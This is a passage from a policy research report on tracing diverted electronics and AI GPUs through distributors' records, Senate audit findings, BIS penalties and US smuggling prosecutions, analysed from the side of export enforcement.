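Privacy is another objection, because a person who buys a gaming card would have to tell a shop, and perhaps the government, where they will use it and what for. Companies may want to keep their computing plans secret, and a central database of every large cluster would attract spies. The privacy objection is weaker if the seller keeps the statement and officials have to request it, since the seller already knows the buyer's name and address.

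BIS's authority comes mainly from a law on exports, so a general duty to record domestic sales might require a new act of Congress.

One argument for requiring sellers to ask domestic buyers about the end user is that smuggling can begin with a domestic sale. US prosecutors have brought cases over chips that buyers obtained in the United States and then allegedly sent abroad. The requirement would also help honest sellers, who now have no duty to ask until something looks wrong. A front buyer could lie, as it can on an export statement, but it would have to name a site and a parent company that the seller or an investigator could check.

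The case is therefore fairly strong for covering data center hardware but weak for covering every gaming card. BIS's existing test of how the maker designed and marketed a card could separate the two, although it would miss clusters built from gaming cards. A threshold based on an order's total TPP could catch the larger clusters if the buyer ordered the cards from one seller.

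## Tracing parts back through electronics distributors

Ordinary electronic components are the longest-running test of distributors' records. A transistor or microcontroller costs far less than a gaming card, and companies sell such parts by the million while asking buyers few questions. Many end up in the Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons that Russia uses against Ukraine. When investigators recover one of these weapons, they know who used the parts and can trace them back through the companies that sold them.

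Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that investigates diverted weapons, has done much of this tracing. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) draws on CAR's records of well over 12,000 components documented in Ukraine since February 2022. One-third of those in Russian missiles and drones carried the marks of US-owned companies. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had shipped such parts directly to Russia since the invasion or knew beforehand about the military use. Diversion typically happened later in the supply chain, often at a distributor.

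### From the wreckage to a buyer

A trace starts with the markings on the part. An investigator takes the weapon apart, photographs the components and records each one's maker, model, and lot, batch or serial number. The German broadcaster DW reports that the model and batch numbers on the transistors in Russia's Geran drones are legible only under a microscope. Conflict Armament Research notes that pictures on social media often lack such details, so its investigators need access to the part itself.

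CAR then sends the maker a trace request. A good reply gives the dates of manufacture and shipment, the distributor that bought the part and, if known, the intended end user. Next, CAR tries to find out who bought the part from the distributor. It compares the answers for different weapons and searches trade data for the companies it has found.

One such trace began with North Korean ballistic missiles that hit Ukraine in 2024. CAR found two components from the same European company in their navigation systems. The company had made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and had legally shipped each to a distributor in Hong Kong about a month later. For a missile that CAR examined in March 2024, the trail led from the distributor to three wholesalers in China. One of them had attended trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's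 leader, had reportedly visited that wholesaler. Another had also bought the type of component CAR found in missiles that September. The wholesalers are the last known holders of the parts before they reached the North Korean factory.

The sales papers listed these wholesalers as end users, although wholesalers buy goods to resell them. The distributor could have questioned that entry without knowing anything about North Korea. The trace also depended on old records. Under a five-year rule like the one in Part 762, a company could have discarded the papers for the 2017 shipment more than a year before the missile landed.

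A trace can fail at any stage:

| Stage | What investigators need | What can end the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered part | Legible markings from the real maker | Damage, or a counterfeit part |
| Maker | A sales record for the part or its batch | No reply, or no record |
| Distributor | The names of its customers | A confidentiality clause, or several possible buyers |
| Later buyers | Records of each resale | An untraceable resale, or assembly into another product |

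Most of these parts have no serial number, so the maker can often trace one only to a batch, which may have gone to several customers. Comparing traces from several weapons helps identify which customer bought the parts. If a distributor had 60 customers and sold each batch to three of them at random, two batches would share a customer about 14% of the time, but three batches would all share one less than 1% of the time. A customer that appears in all three traces therefore deserves a closer look, unless it is so large that it buys from nearly every batch.

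A chip is much harder to trace once a manufacturer has built it into another product. Tang (2026), in *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones*, used company filings and trade records to look for possible routes for the STM32, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Avnet, an authorized distributor, sold STMicroelectronics microcontrollers to Hobbywing, a Chinese firm that builds them into speed controllers for drone motors. Hobbywing's purchases from the subsidiary rose from about $400,000 in 2024 to $1.95 million in 2025. Hobbywing supplied Sanrui, a maker of drone propulsion systems, and one of Sanrui's subsidiaries exported drone products to Russian buyers. BIS put that subsidiary on the Entity List in 2024.

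Tang points out that these records do not prove that any particular chip in a Russian weapon took this route. Avnet declined to discuss Hobbywing but said it screens customers and transactions. Even a perfect end-user record at Avnet would have listed only Hobbywing, and it would have been correct, because Hobbywing does use the chips.

### How often a trace succeeds

*Testimony before the United States Senate* (Spleeters, 2024) gives the clearest figures: by February 2024, CAR had sent more than 1,000 trace requests about weapons in Ukraine and received more than 350 responses, about one for every three. By April 2025, CAR had sent more than 1,500 requests.

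The response rate could understate or overstate how often tracing succeeds. Some makers take many months to reply, so a request still open in February 2024 may have been answered later, but a reply may not name a buyer. Intel once answered a question about distributors by referring CAR to the public list on its website. Makers have also often replied that a part was not subject to export controls when they sold it, in which case they had less reason to ask about the end user.

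CAR had nevertheless identified more than 200 unsanctioned companies of interest, about half of them outside Russia. This was possible with so few replies because many traces, for parts from different makers, led to the same handful of large distributors.

Journalists and advocacy groups have also struggled to get answers from companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre contacted 224 companies whose parts had appeared in Russian military equipment, and 53 responded. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Are Assembled Almost Entirely From Foreign-Made Parts* reports that two manufacturers looked at photographs of parts from the drones and replied that the parts were not theirs. If they were right, their sales records could not have helped trace the parts. CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some of the components it found were counterfeit.

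Other investigators start from trade data instead of a recovered part. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* reports that the Geran-2 investigation found at least 672 shipments of European components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, by 178 companies mostly registered in China and Hong Kong. NAKO's *How Hong Kong Exports European Technology to Russia* reports that a single Hong Kong trader, Woeroon Electronics, made nearly 26,000 shipments worth about $28 million from 2022 to 2024. Distributors' files could connect the first buyer, identified in the maker's records, to the last seller before Russia, which trade data can identify, but these files are usually private.

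Makers and investigators disagree about how far parts can be traced. In January 2025 a European manufacturer told CAR that it could not control onward sales, because it sold mass-produced parts without serial numbers through many distributors, and some buyers resold them online. Spleeters rejects the idea that such chips are impossible to trace, and the North Korean case supports that view. But investigators made that trace only after the weapon had been used. A maker that can look up one batch for an investigator may still be unable to predict which of its thousands of buyers will divert the next one. It could predict this better if it required its distributors to report each sale, as Spleeters recommends.

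### What the Senate found about distributor audits

In September 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to examine four American chipmakers whose products kept appearing in Russian weapons. Its majority staff's report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), found that none of the four audited the export controls of all its distributors every year.

| Company | Trace requests | Audits of distributors' export controls |
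|---|---|---|
| AMD | Answered, typically after three to four months | Yes, but not of every distributor every year |
| Analog Devices | 20 received, no engagement with CAR by March 2024 | Yes, but not of every distributor every year |
| Intel | 31 answered, after 1 to 14 months | Not routinely |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 received, none answered by July 2024 | Not routinely |

Texas Instruments had the right to audit its distributors but did so for export compliance only if it had a specific concern. In July 2023 someone sent the company the names of product families allegedly on their way to Russia, with photographs of the boxes. The supposed source of the products was a customer of its largest distributor. Texas Instruments and the distributor both investigated and blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor.

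Texas Instruments' own website had a similar weakness. When BIS asked who would use some chips that a suspicious buyer had ordered there, the company couldn't say because it had not asked for the end user's name. It could supply only a ticked box in which the buyer denied any military end use.

The four chipmakers could have found some suspicious buyers earlier. In early 2024, BIS gave each company customs data to compare with its sales records, and all of them found customers that posed a risk of diversion. AMD then ran a special report in its commercial risk software and found 11 more. The subcommittee noted that similar data had been available since at least June 2023.

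An audit can establish that a distributor screens its customers and asks who the end users are, but a front buyer may pass both checks. AMD planned a more demanding audit for 2024 that would also test the distributors' records, by examining whether its products were going to the customers they reported.

During the inquiry, Analog Devices told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it would audit all its distributors' export controls annually from its 2025 fiscal year. Texas Instruments started working with CAR after a hearing in February 2024, and its representative described the talks as "very active and productive" that September, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The subcommittee's second report, in December 2024, examined the government's part in the failure. It called the Commerce Department's efforts "inadequate" and said they needed more funding, as Fortune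 (2024) reported.

American parts have continued to reach Russia. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that drones Russia used in late March 2026 contained American components made in late 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Just months from factory to attack* (2026). Every seller in a chain only a few months old should still have its records, so a trace of these components should not fail because the records are too old. Their presence does not prove that the new audits failed, since the components may have come from other makers, and more might have arrived without the audits.

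### The Arrow listing

In October 2025 a trace of this kind led the US government to Arrow Electronics, a Colorado company that is one of the world's largest electronics distributors, with sales of $28 billion in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective October 8, named Arrow China Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), the latter with six aliases. BIS explained that since 2017 countries in the Middle East had recovered debris containing American components from the drones of Iranian-backed groups such as the Houthis. It had information that the two Arrow companies and eight others had facilitated the purchase of some of those components.

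Arrow said at the time that its units fully complied with US rules, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025). On October 17, nine days after the listing took effect, the Commerce Department sent Arrow a letter lifting the restrictions. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Arrow could ship to these units on the same terms as before.

BIS formally removed Arrow China and the six aliases from the list on November 10. It did so because it had new information about how they were related and they had promised to improve their export compliance, and it determined that they did not pose a significant risk. The removal came out alongside the suspension of the 50% rule under the trade agreement with China, but the letter to Arrow came more than three weeks earlier.

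The entry for Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd. remained. Arrow's spokesman had called that company a subsidiary when BIS listed it, but now said that it was not affiliated with Arrow, although the six aliases were. Apparently BIS had combined Arrow's affiliates with an unrelated company of almost the same name, and Arrow's own spokesman had at first made the same mistake.

The case is weak evidence about Arrow's conduct. BIS can list a company with only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of it. BIS did not publish the sales records or say what Arrow's staff knew about the buyers, but it also did not withdraw its statement about the drone parts. An honest distributor can appear in a trace because it sells so many components. To judge whether a distributor was careless, an investigator would need the order, the end-user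 statement if there was one, and any warning signs its staff had seen.

### Three penalties

Traces seldom become public through penalties, but BIS settlements with the following three sellers, none of them distributors, give an idea of what goes wrong. Only Integra sold electronic components, but the other two cases involved distributors.

| Company and date | Goods | Main fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
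| Integra Technologies, December 2024 | Transistors and related items for Russia | Missed a change in the rules | $3.3 million, of which $1.5 million suspended |
| Coastal, April 2026 | Brushes for Chinese chip factories | Lacked formal compliance procedures | $1.7 million, all suspended |
| Container Manufacturing, August 2026 | Goods for a Russian company | Ignored red flags and named the wrong consumer | $1 million |

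Integra sent goods worth $6.67 million to eight Russian customers in 94 shipments between February and October 2023, according to AJOT's *California company settles proposed charges over illegal shipments to Russia*. BIS explained that the company had failed to keep up with the expanding controls on Russia. Integra reported the violations itself. The destination alone should have stopped the sales, so better information about the end users would not have helped much.

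Coastal, a Californian manufacturer, sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The buyers were subsidiaries of the chipmaker SMIC. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that BIS alleged Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures or did not know that these sales required a license. This was closest to a screening failure, though Coastal, unlike Apple or GlobalFoundries, apparently had no established screening system. BIS suspended the penalty because of Coastal's limited ability to pay, and required staff training and an internal audit.

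Container Manufacturing's paperwork named a distributor as the "direct consumer" of its goods, and a distributor in a third country paid on behalf of the Russian customer, according to Global Sanctions' *BIS reaches settlement agreement with Container Manufacturing Ltd over unlawful exports* (2026). BIS treated both facts as evidence that the company knew or should have known that the exports were illegal, and the company admitted all charges. US export filings also have a "direct consumer" category, so an official who searched them for distributors listed that way might find similar cases before any goods turn up in Russia.

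### How GPUs compare

Restricted GPUs should be much easier to trace than transistors. Each Geran drone contains eight to 12 German-made transistors, so Russia's reported goal of 40,000 Geran-2s a year would require up to 480,000 of them. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 per chip. A single server is valuable enough for a distributor to spend an afternoon checking its buyer, but a bag of transistors is not.

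Serial numbers are an even greater advantage, because a server's number can lead to a single buyer instead of three possible wholesalers. But investigators must first find the server, and a smuggled H200 in a locked data center is harder to reach than transistors in the weapons Russia fires at Ukraine. Ukraine's public database of weapon parts had 5,534 components from 190 weapons in March 2026, as DroneXL (2026) reports. Investigators have found an Nvidia product in a Shahed drone, but it was a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines. Nvidia's fastest Orin module has a TPP of about 1,100, well below the thresholds for restricted GPUs.

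Investigators of GPU diversion therefore have to start from documents. C4ADS used Chinese government records, company data and Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments averaged about $268,000 each, compared with roughly $1,100 for Woeroon's shipments of components to Russia, so each GPU shipment is far more worth pursuing. But without a serial number in the trade record, Nvidia cannot tell which of its sales to look up.

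Customs officers sometimes seize GPUs in transit and can use the serial numbers to trace them back. Investigators may then be able to identify every seller and still not know who was going to use the cards, because that name may appear nowhere in the papers. This differs from tracing a missile part, where investigators already know who used it and have to find out who sold it.

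## US prosecutions over front buyers and false export papers

Criminal investigators can get closer to identifying a hidden buyer than a distributor can, because they can order banks, carriers and sellers to hand over records that are normally kept separately. Between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced cases over restricted GPUs against people connected to four American companies: ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade Computer.

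Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty, but the statements below about everyone else are allegations. A criminal complaint, in which an agent swears to the grounds for a charge, does not establish guilt, and neither does an indictment, which is a grand jury's decision to bring charges.

All four companies were in the United States, so investigators can usually examine two sets of papers. The supplier has a file on its sale to the company, which was domestic and carried few compliance duties. The company's own export papers date from when the goods left the country.

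### Janford Realtor

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people over exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a real estate transaction. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied GPUs to the group through an electronics company in Alabama. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), the other three looked for customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

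The indictment describes four exports. Two allegedly brought 400 A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China by wire transfer, never applied for a license, and lied about where the GPUs were going. The announcement does not name the end user listed in the export papers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes a senior Justice Department official who said the scheme involved fake contracts.

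The department did not explain what first drew attention to Janford. The most obvious red flag was that a company with a real estate name was buying data center hardware. BIS recommends comparing an order with the customer's line of business, which would have taken a few minutes here. But the supplier best placed to make that comparison is one of the accused. Whoever sold the GPUs to Raymond's company would have seen only an electronics company buying electronics, so the red flag would not have been visible one step up the supply chain.

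On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the accusations about Janford as allegations.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan.

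Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, or 31% of the $160 million total. Covering Katy, a local news outlet, reports that Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina but paid $53 million. Dennis includes the full $160 million in a total of $974 million in diverted hardware across four cases, so that total overstates how much reached Chinese buyers.

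In *Criminal Complaint*, filed against Gong, BIS special agent O'Neill (2025) describes an unnamed Houston company whose owner, products and dates match Hao Global. The company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from a large American technology company. On March 14, 2025, it scheduled a pickup at the supplier's distribution center. Shipping records show the GPUs in a logistics company's New York warehouse the next day. Other shipping records show that GPUs from this supplier ended up in China, some after passing through Singapore and Malaysia.

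The supplier's invoice could have named the buyer of the GPUs correctly and still been out of date within a day. The department's announcement mentions no charge against the supplier.

Investigators learned more from the logistics company than they could have from the supplier's file. The logistics company's orders typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which shipping papers normally include. In May 2025, a company representative told agents that a Chinese logistics firm had requested the storage, and gave them delivery orders and photographs of opened boxes of Nvidia products. Fourteen pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse, and another 26 were on the way.

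Two days later, agents visited the warehouse and saw people covering Nvidia's labels with the name of an apparently fictitious company. The export filings allegedly described such goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The buyers also allegedly told sellers or officials that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand.

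An official who searched the government's export database for GPU servers would not have found these shipments, because they were described as adapters. According to The Wire China, the workers were also told to cover barcodes. If those barcodes held serial numbers, a customs officer could no longer match a box to its original sale from the outside, though the hardware inside might still carry a serial number.

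After investigators detained the GPUs, some of the suspects allegedly began preparing a new account for BIS. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), another BIS agent's affidavit, accuses Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, of directing discussions about false information on the ultimate customer. BIS therefore has reason to ask when a company created each document in its file. An end-user statement from before the sale is better evidence than one that appears after a detention notice, especially if another company received a copy at the time.

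The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. A dispute over White House documents has delayed the trial of Gong and Yuan in Houston.

### A disclosure order and a ruling on evidence

In June 2026, a Houston judge ordered prosecutors to give the defense nonpublic presidential materials about the decision to relax restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that the judge had previously indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case. The Justice Department argued that the communications were privileged. On June 15 the judge withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

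The Houston order of June 15 concerned a dispute over what prosecutors must disclose to the defense. It did not bar them from showing evidence to the jury. EconoTimes mentions one "decision excluding key evidence" in its overview of five prosecutions, but does not say which case it came from, what the evidence was or why the judge excluded it.

Judges usually exclude evidence because investigators obtained it unlawfully or because it is unreliable or unfair to the defendant. Exclusion does not mean the evidence is false or the defendant is innocent, and the case can continue if the remaining evidence is strong enough. Defendants can often challenge a search of their own phones, but they generally have less basis to object when a bank, carrier or supplier hands over its records. A seller's file can therefore be useful in court even if it is less revealing than the defendants' messages.

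### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles, allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China without licenses between October 2022 and July 2025. Freifeld reported that the GPUs included H100s. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* names Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang as the people behind the company but does not say who sold ALX the GPUs.

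This case depends more than the others on records the government could search itself. Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They found a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The papers for the December shipment allegedly misdescribed the GPUs.

The export papers listed freight forwarders as the recipients, so they named no plausible user of the goods. None of the forwarders had paid ALX, but this was less of a problem because forwarders do not normally pay for the goods they move. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, which suggested that the real users were in China.

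Export filings do not record who paid, so an official would have needed bank or business records to see the mismatch. But the official could have seen from the filings alone that a company founded shortly after the controls began was repeatedly shipping to forwarders, which would have been a good reason to ask for its bank records.

Agents later searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones. The department says the phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips through Malaysia to avoid US export rules. Authorities arrested Geng and Yang in August 2025. They had entered no pleas when the department announced the case, and the department still described the charges as allegations when it updated the announcement in November 2025.

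### Earthmade Computer

The largest of the four cases concerns more than $300 million worth of servers. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says a grand jury charged Lui on three counts, including conspiracy to violate export law.

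Earthmade was a plausible buyer of servers because it sold them. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found many Supermicro-based servers and several Nvidia products on Earthmade's website, though the department did not say who made the servers in the case. An order for dozens of servers would have looked much less strange from Earthmade than from Janford.

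According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents stating that the servers would go to permitted users and destinations. The servers went to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, and then to China. In the first ten months of 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

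In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. They traveled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list indicating that they held controlled GPUs, which could not go to China without a license. In March, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At the same average price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers.

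Unlike the filings in the Houston case, the packing list apparently described the goods accurately, and the alleged lie was about who would use them. The payments came from Malaysia, the declared destination, unlike those at ALX. A bank that looked only for transfers from China would have missed them, but it could still have asked why shipping companies were paying for servers.

The department did not say in its announcement how the investigation began. An FBI official thanked private-sector partners for their help, which suggests at least one company provided information. The same official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. As of December 2026, the case is two months old and the charges remain allegations.

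### What a check could have found

List screening would probably have missed all four companies. The Entity List contains no US persons, and nothing in the charges suggests that any of the four was on another list. The foreign forwarders might have been on a list, but the announcements do not mention it.

BIS's red flags for AI chips would have been more useful, but BIS published them in May 2025, after most of these sales. Its older, general list already warned about customers whose business did not fit the product and about freight forwarders named as the final destination.

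| Company | Would list screening have caught it? | Red flags visible at the time | Did records later help investigators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Probably not | A real estate name and no real estate business | Wire transfers helped show the money came from China, but the role of the supplier's records is unclear |
| Hao Global | Probably not | Very large orders from a company with almost no assets | Yes: pickup and shipping records, and a logistics company's delivery orders and photographs |
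| ALX Solutions | Probably not | Founded just after the controls began, with forwarders as recipients | Yes: export and business records, though the supplier's records are not mentioned |
| Earthmade Computer | Probably not | Few for the manufacturers, but large payments from shipping companies | Yes: the order, the packing list and payment records |

The table benefits from hindsight. Dennis quotes the US attorney in Houston as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". But a supplier may not notice this if the customer pays in advance, because sellers usually examine a buyer's finances out of fear that it won't pay.

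The sellers also could not see all the red flags. Hao Global's supplier received money from Hao Global and may not have known about the transfers from China. The manufacturers that sold to Earthmade did not necessarily know that shipping companies were paying Earthmade. Hao Global's and Earthmade's banks could see the incoming payments but probably not the end-user statements, while investigators could see both.

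A supplier can close part of this gap by asking the reseller both who placed the order and who is paying for it. The supplier would also have reason to question a Malaysian shipping company that claims to need hundreds of AI servers for itself.

The license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 covers Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the three transit countries named in these cases. EconoTimes notes that the papers for shipments in one Los Angeles case appeared valid when the goods left, because the declared destinations did not then require licenses. Such shipments would normally need one today. But BIS could not treat a US headquarters as proof that a buyer is honest, since all four companies were in the United States. A license requirement for GPUs also does little to stop a shipment whose papers describe adapters, unless someone inspects the contents.

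### False entries and outdated entries

A record can fail to identify the user of a GPU because it was false from the start. Examples include the statements Earthmade allegedly gave to manufacturers and the Houston filings that called GPUs adapters. Better checks before shipment can catch such errors.

A record can also be accurate when written but become outdated because it doesn't cover later resales. If a hospital installs a server as promised and sells it three years later, its original end-user statement was correct. Only a report of the resale or a later visit to the hospital could have revealed that it no longer had the server.

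Whether a buyer's promise not to resell was false depends on what the buyer intended when it signed. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur receives a server at the declared address and sends it to Shenzhen a week later. If it planned this from the start, the promise was false even though the address was right. If it meant to use the server but then went bankrupt, the promise was true when signed and the record became inaccurate only later. The delivery papers could look identical in both cases, so investigators often need messages, payments or earlier orders to tell them apart.

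The four prosecutions mostly involve records that contained false information. In the Houston case, the supplier's record was also incomplete, because its invoice could name the right purchaser without showing which warehouse held the GPUs the next day. The export papers for that sale were false even though the invoice was true.

Prosecutors are much more likely to bring cases over false papers than over later resales, because they have to prove willful conduct and a lie on a form is good evidence of it. If an honest buyer's old server is resold, there may be no case, or only one against the later seller. These prosecutions therefore cannot show whether false papers or later resales are the more common failure.

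A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let *f* be the share of end-user statements that are false when signed, and *m* the share of servers that move to a new user each year without anyone updating the seller's file. If servers that have moved never return to their first users, then:

share of files naming the current user after *t* years = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *m*)^*t*

Suppose 3% of files are false at delivery (*f*) and 5% of the GPUs move to a new user each year (*m*). These inputs are invented. At delivery, 97% of the files are correct, falling to about 83% after three years and 75% after five. If sellers prevented every false statement, the five-year figure would rise only to 77%. If they instead learned of every later move, it would stay at 97%. False statements therefore matter less for identifying users as the hardware ages.

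False statements about who will use the GPUs may be a more urgent problem for export enforcement than later transfers of the hardware. A buyer who lies about the user probably has something to hide, while many later transfers would be ordinary sales of used equipment. A system meant to stop smugglers should therefore concentrate on false statements, but one meant to track the hardware would have to deal with both.

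Even these investigations have not publicly identified a data center in China that uses the GPUs. Fox's affidavit calls a Hong Kong logistics company the "ultimate customer" for some of the Houston goods, although a logistics company is unlikely to need them itself. The company was affiliated with a Shenzhen supplier of AI equipment, which may have resold the goods. In the Earthmade case, the email mentions only a buyer in China. Investigators may know more than they have published, but they do not need to identify the final user to prove that someone exported a GPU without a license.

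### Orders that sellers questioned

A Georgia case is the best public evidence of companies questioning a buyer before shipment. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The charges are allegations, and the servers in the orders described below never shipped.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a California hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. English claimed to represent a Thai company and signed a certification that the servers were not for China. In January 2024, the hardware company received more than $20 million as partial payment.

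Problems with the order began when English asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion about its compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. In February, the chip's manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. The sale did not go through.

These checks were better than screening a name. One employee noticed who was missing from an email, and the chipmaker looked for the user instead of relying on the signature. They did this after more than $20 million had been paid, when the hardware company had a strong commercial reason to finish the sale.

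In April 2024, English allegedly approached the same hardware company again on behalf of a different Thai firm, ordered another 500 servers and signed a statement naming that firm as the end user. This sale also failed. A screening program that compared only company names might have treated the new customer as unrelated, but a search for the signatory's name would have found the earlier order. Sellers should therefore keep searchable records of signatories' names, including for orders they never filled.

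The department does not say that the hardware company formally refused either order or reported the buyers to BIS. The "Know Your Customer" guidance does not generally require such reports. Nearly two years passed between the second order and the charges, which gave the same people time to try another seller.

The complaints cite evidence from the failed orders, including both certifications, the payment and the email about the missing Thai customer, along with the defendants' text messages. Although none of the 1,250 servers had shipped, prosecutors could use the certifications to argue that the men had lied about the end user.

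## The Super Micro case: inspections after delivery

Both Georgia orders failed before any server left the warehouse. Once a server ships, the seller's file can show only its intended destination, but an inspection can show whether it arrived and is still there. Sellers inspect to avoid supplying a buyer who has already passed the last shipment to someone else. Governments inspect to find diversion and learn whose license applications to refuse.

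The best-known test of such inspections is the prosecution of three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker also known as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the three used replicas to deceive the company's auditors, and that some of these replicas were then in place for a US government inspection.

### Company audits and end-use checks

A seller can visit a buyer for an audit only if the sales contract allows visits or the buyer wants further deliveries enough to agree to one. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of US end-use checks: pre-license checks, done before goods ship, and post-shipment verifications, done after delivery.

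| | Company audit | US end-use check |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The seller's staff or an auditor it hires | Mostly BIS officers stationed abroad |
| What allows the visit | The contract, or the buyer's wish for more goods | Usually the cooperation of the buyer and the host country |
| What the inspector can compare | The seller's own sales and serial numbers | Export filings, licenses and any files BIS has requested |
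| What follows a failure | The seller can stop deliveries | BIS can list the buyer, refuse licenses or open an investigation |
| Main weakness | The seller earns money if the buyer passes | There are few officers |

Companies can have strict written rules for checking AI server sales. Taiwanese prosecutors say buyers of Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs must be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell, according to Focus Taiwan. If an order exceeds eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies must also inspect the site. The technicians can judge whether a room has enough power and cooling, but the sales staff have less reason to look for problems because they could lose the sale if they find any.

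### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications. The checks cover everything BIS controls, and the report doesn't break them down by product, so GPUs may account for only a small part of them.

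BIS officers at US embassies and consulates made about 1,620 of the checks, or 88%. They had made over 1,400 in the previous fiscal year, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. BIS had 11 officers abroad as of 2025, according to a congress.wiki summary (2025), so each made an average of almost 150 checks a year, or about three a week, often in several countries. The bill would place at least 20 officers abroad. BIS also requested $239 million for national security work in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), about twice the 2024 amount.

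Other staff make the remaining checks. In a report on firearms exports, GAO criticized BIS for using International Trade Administration staff without guidance on how to handle potentially conflicting duties. That agency also promotes American exports, so its staff may have to inspect the same companies they help to buy American goods.

### The charges and the pleas

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

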